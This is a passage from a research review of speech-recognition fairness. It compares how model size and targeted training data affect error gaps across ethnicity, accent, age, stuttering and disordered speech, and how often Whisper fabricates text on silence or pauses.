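| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 | 1.26 | 3.28 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.09 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 | 3.67 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
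| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 | 1.35 | 2.53 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 1.60 | 2.28 |

In all three families, the larger model made fewer errors on Black speakers and had a lower ratio across the seven groups. This is the best evidence so far that making a model larger can reduce an ethnic gap. For Whisper large-v3, the difference in errors between Black and white speakers was no longer statistically significant.

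Whisper large-v3 is still less accurate for some racial groups than for others. Its error rate was lowest for Asian speakers, at 3.3%, and three times as high for Black speakers. The rate for white speakers was nearly as high as for Black speakers, although everyone read the same sentences. The Black–white gap closed because white speakers gained little from the larger models. Between Whisper small and large-v3, the error rate fell by only about a tenth for white speakers but by 45% for Black speakers.

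The choice of groups can reverse the conclusion about which model has the smaller gap. In the Granite family, the larger model had a lower ratio across the seven groups but a larger Black–white gap, both as a difference and as a ratio. Similarly, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made fewer errors than Whisper large-v3 for all seven groups and had a slightly lower ratio across them, but its Black–white gap was 5.7 points, compared with 0.8 for Whisper.

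Qwen3-ASR-1.7B also shows how the absolute gap and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. Its error rate for Black speakers was 8.45%, the lowest of the nine models in the study, but that was still 3 times its 2.79% rate for white speakers. Qwen could match the 1.58 ratio of the far less accurate wav2vec2 by lowering its error rate for Black speakers to 4.4%, or by raising its rate for white speakers to 5.3%. The second change would improve the ratio just as much without helping anyone. A Black user who wants a usable transcript would be better off with Qwen than with wav2vec2. When an employer compares transcripts of Black and white job applicants, the ratio and the absolute gap both matter, because errors then put one group at a disadvantage.

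On accents, the families diverged. Ginjala and colleagues used volunteers' recordings from Common Voice, sorted into six accents:

| Model | Indian | African | US | Lowest of the six | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 17.6% | 20.3% | 11.5% | 6.3% | 3.23 |
| Whisper medium | 13.2% | 11.5% | 8.8% | 4.2% | 3.15 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% | 3.6% | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.1% | 9.6% | 7.5% | 4.1% | 2.72 |
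| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.8% | 8.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 1.82 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 10.4% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 3.30 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.9% | 16.1% | 10.6% | 4.3% | 3.74 |

The ratio for Whisper rose from 3.23 to 5.34. The whole increase came between medium and large-v3, which differ in training data as well as size, so size alone may not explain it. Small and medium were trained on the same data, and both the accent ratio and the ethnicity ratio fell from small to medium. Large-v3's trouble with Indian accents came from inserted words, which made up half of its errors there, while it substituted wrong words less often than the smaller models did.

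The increase is also statistically uncertain. When Ginjala and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 511 Indian-accented recordings, the error rate for large-v3 ranged from 9% to 44%, because the transcripts of a few recordings contained many inserted words. The African accent group has only 51 recordings, so the larger Granite model's apparent decline on that accent is uncertain too.

An accent gap that is small on clear recordings may widen in worse conditions. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest accent ratio of the nine models, 1.82, but moderate background noise raised it to 2.96. The error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents did not increase.

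### A closer test of encoder size

Larger models in a recognizer family normally have both a larger encoder and a larger text-writing part. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, varied only the encoder. They connected the encoders of Whisper small, medium and Large V2 to the same language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained only the connecting part, on the same 100 hours of English. On Fair-Speech, the error rate for Black speakers stayed at about twice the rate for Asian speakers, at 2.03 times with the small encoder, 2.16 times with the medium one and 1.99 times with the large one.

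With complete Whisper models, the error ratio between the same two groups on the same dataset fell from 4.04 for small to 3.28 for medium. That improvement may have come from the larger decoder, or it may have depended on the encoder and decoder being trained together. But Kolluri and colleagues' systems also made many more errors, 21.6% overall with the largest encoder, and high error rates tend to push ratios toward 1. The two results are compatible, but neither isolates the effect of model size.

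Kolluri and colleagues also shrank the encoders by removing layers and then retraining the connection. Companies often do this to run a model more cheaply. Removing two of the largest encoder's 32 layers lowered the overall error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%, a harm that a developer who checked only the average would have missed. Removing eight layers raised the error rate to 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers. The absolute gap between the two groups grew from 13.5 points with the full encoder to 24.5, while the ratio fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92. If adding layers had the opposite effect, it would reduce both groups' error rates by about the same proportion, so the absolute gap would shrink while the ratio stayed about the same. But removing layers from a finished model is not the exact opposite of training a larger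 one, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Chance differences between training runs

Most of these studies test one trained copy of each model. A random number called the seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees its training examples, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even if everything else is the same.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) ran a controlled test of a suggestion they and a colleague had made in April, that accent gaps depend more on how strongly a recognizer compresses the sound before it reaches the language model than on the size of that language model. They retrained parts of Granite-Speech-2B on 460 hours of audiobooks, at five levels of compression and with six random seeds.

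With compression held constant, the error rate for Black speakers on Fair-Speech varied by 4.7 points between seeds. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three levels of compression, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap (measured as the absolute gap divided by the overall error rate), and compression explained 8%. For gaps by gender and age, compression explained far more than the seed. A standard test would not have shown the differences between seeds, since the six models' error rates on audiobooks were within 0.04 points of one another.

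The researchers calculated how far apart two models must be before the difference is larger than chance in training would produce. For the ratio across ethnic groups, the threshold was 0.77. For the ratio across accents, it was 3.38. These figures can serve as a rough check on the April results:

| Family | Change in ethnicity ratio with size | Above 0.77? | Change in accent ratio with size | Above 3.38? |
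|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, small to large-v3 | −0.91 | yes | +2.11 | no |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6B to 1.7B | −0.65 | no | −0.90 | no |
| Granite-Speech, 2B to 8B | −0.25 | no | +0.44 | no |

Only Whisper's improvement on ethnicity passes the thresholds, and that comparison includes a change of training data. None of the changes in accent ratio pass. The thresholds come from partly retraining a single model, and the researchers warn that these values are accurate only to an order of magnitude and differ between training setups. They may be too strict for large systems. When the team used 960 hours of more varied audiobooks, the random seed had a larger effect than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 with 460 hours. More data can therefore make the error gaps between groups depend less on chance, even if it does not shrink them. Still, the ethnicity ratio fell in all three model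 families, which is better evidence than any one of the three changes.

### Training on speech from the affected groups

If a gap comes mainly from speech missing from the training data, adding that speech should narrow it more than enlarging the model would. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*. They tested five sizes of Whisper on conversations between people with 26 different English accents, then trained each model further on recordings from the same collection. The spread is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the accents.

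| Whisper model | Average error rate | Spread | Average after extra training | Spread after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 96.0% | 124.0 | 48.9% | 54.1 |
| Base | 65.5% | 103.6 | 38.7% | 47.9 |
| Small | 67.8% | 120.5 | 32.9% | 39.4 |
| Medium | 61.1% | 92.6 | 31.8% | 47.6 |
| Large | 58.3% | 114.0 | 26.7% | 30.1 |

Before the extra training, larger models had lower average error rates, but the spread in error rates showed no clear trend with size. After the training, even the tiny model had a lower average and less than half the spread of the original large model. The retrained large model had the lowest average and the smallest spread, which suggests that size helps more once the training data includes the relevant accents.

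The original spread of 114 points is possible only if the error rate for at least one accent exceeds 100%, which requires many inserted words. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models learning to stop inserting text, or to follow this collection's transcription style, rather than from recognizing the accents better. Swain and colleagues also tried training methods that penalize unequal results. Combining these with ordinary training lowered the large model's average error rate further, to 24.1%, but left the spread at 30.8 points.

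Targeted training data has narrowed the gap for Black American speakers but has not closed it. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of Black and white tutors. In human transcripts, the Black tutors' teaching talk was of higher quality, but this advantage disappeared when software rated the tutors from automatic transcripts. Additional training on Black speech reduced the difference in recognition accuracy and its effect on the ratings, but eliminated neither.

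Li and colleagues found that the gains from such training can also fail to carry over to recordings from other sources. Training Whisper on CORAAL lowered its average error rate on other CORAAL recordings from 34% to 27%, but its error rate on the Princeville documentary rose from 29% to 82%. The model had evidently adapted to something about the CORAAL recordings or transcripts that did not apply to the film. Balanced data may not be enough either. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a recognizer trained on equal amounts of each dialect was still more accurate on some than on others.

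Speech in a particular dialect is hard to find in a large collection because recordings rarely come with dialect labels. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* describes a classifier trained on CORAAL interviews and YouTube videos to detect African American English, so that engineers could select suitable training recordings automatically. This makes targeted collection easier as datasets grow, but someone still has to decide to look for the dialect.

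### How to isolate the effect of scale

A convincing test would need several models that differ only in size, trained on the same recordings. A second series would keep the size constant and increase the amount of data while leaving each group's share unchanged. A third would add the same number of hours, but take them all from the worst-served groups. Comparing the second and third series would show whether those groups need more data in general or more of their own speech. Researchers would have to train each model several times with different seeds. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that detecting a change of 0.5 takes about five runs per model for the ethnicity ratio and 94 for the accent ratio. Training each model 94 times would be too expensive, so a study of accents would need a more stable measure, such as each group's own error rate.

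The test recordings matter as much as the models. Every group should read the same sentences with the same kind of microphone, and a separate set of recorded conversations should capture the grammar that the scripted sentences leave out. Researchers should choose which pairs of groups to compare in advance, because that choice can easily reverse a result, and they should count inserted words separately.

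Synthetic speech gives researchers more control than real recordings do, because they can change the voice while keeping the words and style the same. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) had a speech synthesizer read 120 texts in 24 voices and ten styles, and used the resulting 28,800 recordings to examine ten open models and two closed-source ones. The voices cover American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin accents but not African American English. They also all come from one synthesizer, whose version of an accent may differ from how people actually speak, so such recordings can supplement real ones but not replace them.

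Part of this study would require no new training. Running the OWLS models of Chen and colleagues on Fair-Speech would show how error gaps between ethnic groups change over a 72-fold increase in model size with the same training data. However, there is only one model of each size, so this test would not control for chance differences between training runs.

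## Children, older speakers, stuttering and disordered speech

Children's voices are higher than adults', and their pronunciation is less consistent. People who stutter repeat or stretch sounds, and conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy can weaken control of the speech muscles. Ordinary training data contains little speech of these kinds. For disordered speech, researchers have tried both larger general models and targeted training data on the same speakers, so the two remedies can be compared fairly directly. They have rarely done this for race or accent.

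### Dutch children and older adults

In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine recognizers from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI on Jasmin, a collection of Dutch and Flemish speech. They also trained three recognizers of their own on about 690 hours of speech by native adults. When native speakers in the Netherlands read aloud, all twelve did best on teenagers, less well on older adults and worst on children. The largest gap between two age groups was 16 percentage points. When people talked to a machine instead, most recognizers did about equally badly on children and older adults. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) reports a gap for both age groups in English and Chinese too.

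Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, had found a similar pattern with an earlier recognizer on the same collection. These are their word error rates for reading aloud, by region of the Netherlands:

| Speakers | West | Transitional | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | no data | 33.2% | 38.2% | 34.8% |
| Teenagers | 19.3% | 22.9% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
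| Older adults | 20.8% | 23.7% | 17.0% | 35.7% |

Recognizers did badly on children in every region, but they did much worse on older adults than on teenagers only in the south. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because older people there have stronger regional accents. All twelve recognizers in the 2026 tests still had the most trouble with older readers from the south, while in Flanders most of them made fewer errors on older readers than on teenagers. Accent may therefore explain much of the apparent age gap for older adults.

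Adding general training data did not by itself change the pattern. Whisper Large V2 was trained on about a thousand times as many hours as one of the three custom recognizers, yet the two performed roughly equally and had similar gaps between groups. The custom recognizer also benefited from large-scale training, however, because it used sound features that a Meta model had learned from other recordings. Newer releases were not reliably better either. Between June 2024 and July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch service got worse in 19 of the 20 combinations of speaker group and type of speech, and its gaps between age groups hardly changed. Microsoft doesn't disclose its training data, so the cause is unknown.

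For older adults, though, extra training on their speech does not always work better than using a general model. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (2025) compared speech recognizers on conversations between older Dutch adults and a geriatric care chatbot, and general multilingual models beat models with extra training on older Dutch speakers.

### Gaps that human listeners share

A recognizer may do badly on a group because the sound gives fewer clues to the words, or because the recognizer has not learned to use the clues. Human listeners help to separate these explanations. Suppose a recognizer gets 5% of words wrong for adults and 15% for children:

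| | Adults | Children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer | 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Listeners, if they share the gap | 4% | 12% | 3 |
| Listeners, if only the machine has it | 4% | 5% | 1.25 |

If human listeners also make more errors on children's speech than on adults', then children's speech is harder for everyone, and the recognizer transcribes it about as well as people do. A gap that only the recognizer shows is stronger evidence of a flaw, because ordinary experience of the language is enough for people to understand children, and the recognizer's training has not provided it. There is also more reason to expect better training to remove that gap.

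Huisman (2026), in *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, had 20 adults transcribe 40 sentences spoken by children aged 7 to 11, hearing each sentence once. The listeners got 17.6% of words wrong, Google's telephone recognizer 12.8%, and the best of the three custom models 18.5%. Neither recognizer differed significantly from the listeners. Parents did no better than the other listeners. In a trial run, one person's error rate fell from 20.4% to 13.7% when they could hear each sentence three times instead of once, although practice on the same sentences must have helped.

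*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a wider set of speakers, including older adults and Flemish speakers. Recognizers performed about as well as native listeners and sometimes better. Weng's *Human vs AI* found that error rates on older adults' speech rose and fell together for people and recognizers, so both may struggle with the same speakers.

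Recognizers are evidently not far behind people on these recordings, but the children's test doesn't establish that listeners have the same gap between children and adults, because it contained no adult sentences. The sample was also easier than the full collection, because Huisman left out unclear recordings and sentences of four words or fewer. Very short sentences had raised every recognizer's error rate in the larger Dutch study.

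Training a recognizer on a person's speech may reduce its errors even when human listeners also struggle to understand that person. *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) studied one person with severe dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by poor control of the speech muscles. Listeners and three general recognizers, including Whisper large-v3, all got more than 70% of words wrong on average. After extra training on this person's speech, recognizers made fewer errors than the listeners, which shows that the recordings contained clues that strangers could not use. The recognizers' error rates still stayed above 23%.

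People can learn to use such clues too. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker whom untrained listeners could not understand at all from sound alone. A recognizer built for this speaker got 57% of characters wrong. Three of the speaker's four assistants did worse, but the best got 42% wrong. Strangers' error rates are therefore a poor estimate of the lowest error rate achievable on severely disordered speech.

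### Stuttering

In *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025), Sridhar and Wu, two researchers who stutter, tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second podcast clips. Sridhar transcribed each clip twice, once with every repetition and filler and once with only the intended words. Scored against the intended words, the results were:

| Model | Fluent clips | Stuttered clips | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
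| Whisper Large V2 | 23.4% | 48.9% | 25.5 | 2.09 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.0% | 42.0% | 19.0 | 1.83 |

The gap narrowed by both measures, and almost all the improvement was in stuttered speech. The newer model is about the same size but was trained on several times as much audio, so the overall growth in training data is a plausible cause. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Sridhar and Wu ran the older model through OpenAI's online service and the newer one through another platform.

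Both versions did worst on repeated sounds, as in "j-j-just". The error rate on such clips was 13 to 25% higher than the average for stuttered speech and more than double the rate for fluent speech. Whisper did better on repeated whole words and fillers such as "um". These also occur in fluent speech, so a general collection of speech probably contains more examples of them than of repeated sounds, which are more specific to stuttering.

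The newer model handled repetitions worse than its predecessor. It transcribed repeated words less faithfully and tended to remove repeated sounds, writing "so just" where the older version wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just". Many readers would prefer the tidier version, but a speech therapist needs the repetitions, and some people who stutter want a transcript to represent how they speak. The right transcript depends on what the user wants it for, so developers cannot settle the question with more data.

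Invented text also became rarer, falling from 14% to 2.9% of stuttered clips and from 3.3% to 0.9% of fluent ones. The method may exaggerate the decline, because Sridhar and Wu checked a transcript by hand only if it contained more than four inserted words or if two runs of the model disagreed strongly. The newer model often added just one or two words to finish a sentence, and they would have missed such an addition if it appeared in both runs.

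### Larger models and targeted data on the same speakers

Google's Project Euphonia has the clearest comparison for disordered speech. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (Jiang, Tobin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project has gathered 1.2 million recordings and that reviewers have checked and corrected the transcripts of 350,000. *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan, 2024) describes training on 1,158 hours of this speech. None of the test speakers or phrases appeared in the training data for the general models.

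They compared a small recognizer of about 140 million parameters with Google's Universal Speech Model, which has 2 billion. They tested each with and without the Euphonia recordings, and also adapted the small one separately to each speaker. The error rates below are for the same 1,134 utterances:

| Recognizer | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Small, general training | 38.2% |
| Large, general training | 28.8% |
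| Small, plus disordered speech | 26.4% |
| Large, plus disordered speech | 17.5% |
| Small, adapted to each speaker | 11.3% |

Moving from the small model to the large general model removed 25% of errors. Adding disordered speech to the training data removed 31% of the small model's errors and 39% of the large model's, though these recordings made up only about 1% of the large model's transcribed training speech. If each further move to a larger model also removed a quarter of the remaining errors, it would take nearly two to match that 39% reduction. The large model also had a new design and different general training data, so size may explain only part of the 25% reduction.

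The large model lost no accuracy on ordinary speech, with an error rate of 2.4% on clean audiobooks both before and after. But when Tobin and colleagues gave the disordered speech in the mixture a hundred times the best weight, the error rate for mildly affected speakers rose to 15.1%, above the original 10.7%.

With the best mixture, errors fell by about a third at every level of severity, from 10.7% to 7.3% for mild impairments and from 48.1% to 31.3% for severe ones. Targeted data greatly helped people with severe impairments and narrowed the gap between these groups from 37 to 24 points, but the error rate for severe impairments was still 4.3 times the rate for mild ones, barely down from 4.5 times.

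The Speech Accessibility Project, a collaboration between the University of Illinois and five technology companies, has made similar recordings available to outside researchers. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's 1.1-billion-parameter Parakeet model on about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. On 41 new speakers, the share of wrong characters fell from 12.2% to 6.1%. Whisper large-v3, a larger model without this extra training, got 12.7% wrong.

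The halving is partly an effect of repeated sentences. The project asks many people to say the same prompts, so the model had seen many of the test sentences in training. In a separate analysis of 124 new speakers, extra training removed 84% of errors on familiar sentences but only 35% on new ones. The results for new sentences are a better guide to everyday use. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the speakers by how many characters Whisper got wrong:

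| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Parakeet before | Parakeet after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5 to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15 to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Here the speakers who started with the most errors also had the largest proportional reduction, so the gap between groups narrowed in both absolute and relative terms. Still, nearly a third of characters were wrong for the worst-served group. Errors also vary with the type of speech. For the most severely affected speakers in the same project, *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports a word error rate of 7.9% on commands to a digital assistant but 30.5% on spontaneous speech.

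Increasing model size alone can greatly reduce recognition errors for some speech disorders. *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (2026) reports that, without any extra training, the word error rate on disordered voices fell from 68.8% with Whisper tiny to 23.2% with small and 12.2% with medium. This is the strongest evidence that larger general-purpose models help the speakers covered in this section. People with damaged voices may still form consonants and vowels in the usual way, which could explain why ordinary training carries over so well.

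The evidence on dysarthric speech is less encouraging. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) compared models from different families and found that size explained only 2% of the variation in error rates. A model with 24 billion parameters had an error rate of 13.9% and one with 12 billion had 41.2%, but much smaller dedicated recognizers also did well. Differences in the models' design and training could hide an effect of size.

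*Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) compared the effects of model size and personal adaptation within the Whisper family. After training on other dysarthric speakers, Whisper small had an error rate of 49.3%. Using Whisper medium instead lowered this to 45.5%, while adapting the small model to each speaker's own recordings lowered it to 32.6%. The last figure somewhat understates the error because it includes only the best model for each speaker, but the difference is large. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) found that, for patients recovering from a stroke, the medium model was not significantly better than the small one once both had trained on relevant speech.

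### Targeted data on top of a large general model

Supporters of scaling can reply that developers don't have to choose between growth and targeted data, because targeted data works best when a large general model has already learned the language. In the Euphonia comparison, the large model clearly beat the small one when both were trained on the same recordings of disordered speech. Developers seem to agree, since *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that every entry built on a large public recognizer, either Whisper or Parakeet.

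A general model also reduces how much speech a person has to record for adaptation. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber and Kernahan, 2026) adapted Whisper to one dysarthric speaker. The error rate on read speech was 15.8% with 1.4 hours of recordings, 10.7% with 22.5 hours, and 9.7% with all of the roughly 100 hours available. The first hour or so made the system fairly useful only because Whisper had already been trained on ordinary speech.

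Training only on speech from the target group can fail outright. In *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Google researchers trained a language-model recognizer on Euphonia recordings of disordered speech, on audiobooks, or on both. Training on either collection alone gave very poor results on other speech, and a mixture with 30% disordered speech worked best. For a Hungarian speaker with dysarthria, however, *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) reports that extra training on typical speech had little effect, while training on dysarthric speech greatly reduced errors.

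This reply is convincing about the best final system, but even on this view, general growth leaves much of the gap. In the Euphonia test, the benefits of model size and targeted recordings were also closer to additive than to mutually reinforcing, since the recordings removed 11.8 points of error from the small model and 11.3 from the large one. A newer general model is not always a better starting point either. Huber and Kernahan got worse results when they started from Qwen3-ASR, even though it beats Whisper on ordinary American speech.

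In the Euphonia comparison, the small recognizer adapted to each speaker had the lowest error rate, but adaptation takes the most effort from users, who must first record their speech. Some cannot easily read prompts, operate a recording device or speak for long, and a progressive disease can change a person's speech until the model no longer fits. Tobin and colleagues therefore argue for including disordered speech in the training data for general recognizers, so that people with impairments can use them without making recordings first.

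## Invented text in transcripts

Some speech disorders cause long pauses, and pauses can lead a recognizer to fabricate text. The word error rate is undefined for a recording without speech, because it divides by the number of spoken words, which is zero. Researchers therefore play silence, music or noise to a recognizer and count how often it outputs text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that any such text is fabricated, because the correct transcript is empty.

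### How silence becomes a sentence

Most of this research concerns Whisper, which works through audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter clips to that length. Its decoder writes one piece of text at a time until it outputs a marker that ends the transcript. If nobody is speaking, it should output the marker immediately. The invented probabilities below show how it can write a sentence instead:

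| Text so far | Most likely next piece | Its probability | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Thank | 45% | 40% |
| Thank | you | 98% | 1% |
| Thank you | for | 60% | 38% |
| Thank you for | watching | 99% | under 1% |
| Thank you for watching | (end) | 97% | 97% |

The options at the first step are close in probability, but each word written then makes the next one more likely, whatever the audio contains. If the software always takes the most likely piece, it will write "Thank you for watching" every time it processes this clip, even though the model assigned a 40% probability to writing nothing. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives the same general explanation, that when the audio offers little evidence, the decoder relies mainly on what it has learned about likely text.

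Whisper's training data helps explain why "Thank" is a likely output. The model learned from internet captions, which do not always match the audio. A caption may thank the viewers or credit the subtitler while only music is playing, which trains the model to produce that text from music. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues found traces of such captions when they ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech for *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). The model produced words for 40.3% of the clips. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth, and some outputs credited the subtitles to the Amara.org community.

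Software can also compare several candidate transcripts and keep the most probable one. When Barański and colleagues combined speech with other sounds, comparing five candidates instead of one raised the fabrication rate from 19.5% to 28.2% and doubled the share of fabrications containing stock phrases. Comparing more candidates should have helped if fabrications came from a hasty choice of the first word. The increase suggests that the model assigns those phrases a high probability, and that the way the software searches for a transcript is not the main problem.

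How often invented text appears depends more on the length of a recording than on the type of sound in it. When the researchers cut or joined the same 200 sounds to different lengths, Whisper fabricated text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. They also added other sounds before or after 80 spoken sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly. One second of added sound caused detectable fabrication in 0.3% of cases, and thirty seconds caused it in 44.5%.

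Sometimes the decoder writes the same phrase over and over. It can loop because it relies on the text it has already written, but the fault seems to lie in how it uses the audio. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues collected 102 recordings that tended to cause loops in Whisper large-v3. They then replaced the output of one internal component at a time with its output for a recording that caused no loop. Doing this to the cross-attention, which draws on the audio, in one of the 32 decoder layers stopped 76% of the loops. Changing the components that process the text already written had no measurable effect.

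Glazer and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell speech from other sounds using only the decoder's internal activity. It made no mistakes when using activity from layers 10 to 28, even though the researchers had focused on sounds that Whisper transcribed as coherent words. The model therefore already contains the information it needs to leave the transcript empty, but that information does not reliably control its output. A larger model that distinguishes sounds better may not fix this failure.

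### About one transcript in a hundred

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of fabrication in ordinary use, tested speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran 13,140 interview segments through OpenAI's online Whisper service in April and May 2023. Fabricated text usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed fabrication in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses any fabrication that was the same in both transcripts.

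The fabrications often followed accurately transcribed speech. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". After "Cinderella danced with the prince and", it wrote "Thank you for watching!" Koenecke and colleagues judged the fabrications harmful in 38% of the transcripts that contained them. Of all the transcripts with fabrications, 19% included violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% included invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% included false signs of authority, such as a made-up web address. Some fell into more than one category.

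Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from a comparison group. The researchers attributed this difference to pauses, since 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others. But pauses seem to explain only part of it. In their statistical model, raising the voiceless share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of fabrication by about 28%, while the observed rate was about 40% higher. Longer utterances also carried a greater risk, but this would narrow the gap, because speakers with aphasia said fewer words per segment.

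Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable fabrications when they ran the 187 segments through recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, and another recognizer might fail on different ones. The comparison shows that a recognizer can process these recordings without inventing text, but not that the other systems never invent it.

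By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments (6%) still caused Whisper to fabricate text. Some of the improvement was likely due to chance, since the researchers had selected segments that failed in at least one of two runs. But in the spring those segments had produced fabricated text in 312 of 374 runs (83%), so chance alone cannot explain the drop. Koenecke and colleagues credit updates that OpenAI made in late November. One update let users skip silences, although the researchers did not use that setting. They report no increase in the model's size.

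### More parameters and more data

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of model size more directly. They tested Whisper models on up to 1,000 clips from each of several collections, and had the language model GPT-4o mini compare each transcript with the reference. The table shows the share of transcripts that it classified as fabricated:

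| Whisper model | Supreme Court | Meetings | Home recordings | Medical consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 31.6% | 26.3% | 41.9% | 16.8% |
| Small (English only) | 16.4% | 13.7% | 19.7% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 14.4% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 6.2% |
| Large | 14.8% | 12.9% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Large V2 | 15.5% | 15.8% | 17.9% | 6.9% |
| large-v3 | 15.4% | 10.1% | 15.8% | 4.5% |

Fabrication fell steeply between the tiny and small models, then leveled off without disappearing in the larger ones. On the Supreme Court recordings, the fabrication rate was 15.4% for large-v3 and 14.4% for medium, a difference within sampling error for 1,000 clips. Their word error rates were also nearly equal, at 18.8% and 18.7%.

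The automated judge adds further uncertainty. It agreed with human annotators on 60% of a sample of bad transcripts, while two humans agreed with each other on 71%. It was also given only text, so it could easily have misclassified garbled transcripts as invented ones. It labeled 14.8% of the Supreme Court transcripts from an encoder-only wav2vec2 model as fabricated, although that model has no decoder to generate fluent sentences. The steep fall in fabrications among the smallest models is too large to dismiss, but it may partly reflect fewer garbled transcripts.

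Human listeners provide a better check. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) hired ten annotators to compare transcripts from seven recognizers with recordings of companies' calls with investors. The researchers chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed most, so the fabrication rates are far above those in everyday use. GPT-4o mini performed poorly against the human labels. Of the Whisper large-v3 transcripts that GPT-4o mini flagged as fabricated, only 30% really were, and it missed more than a third of the real cases.

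The annotators found fabrication in 43.8% of the transcripts from Whisper Large V2 and 23.8% of those from large-v3. Other tests have also compared these two models, which are about the same size but had very different amounts of training data:

| Test | Large V2 | large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult clips from investor calls | 43.8% | 23.8% |
| Meetings | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| Supreme Court | 15.5% | 15.4% |
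| Stuttered podcast clips | 14% | 2.9% |
| Background hiss, no speech | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| Music | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Other sounds without speech | 98.8% | 89.9% |

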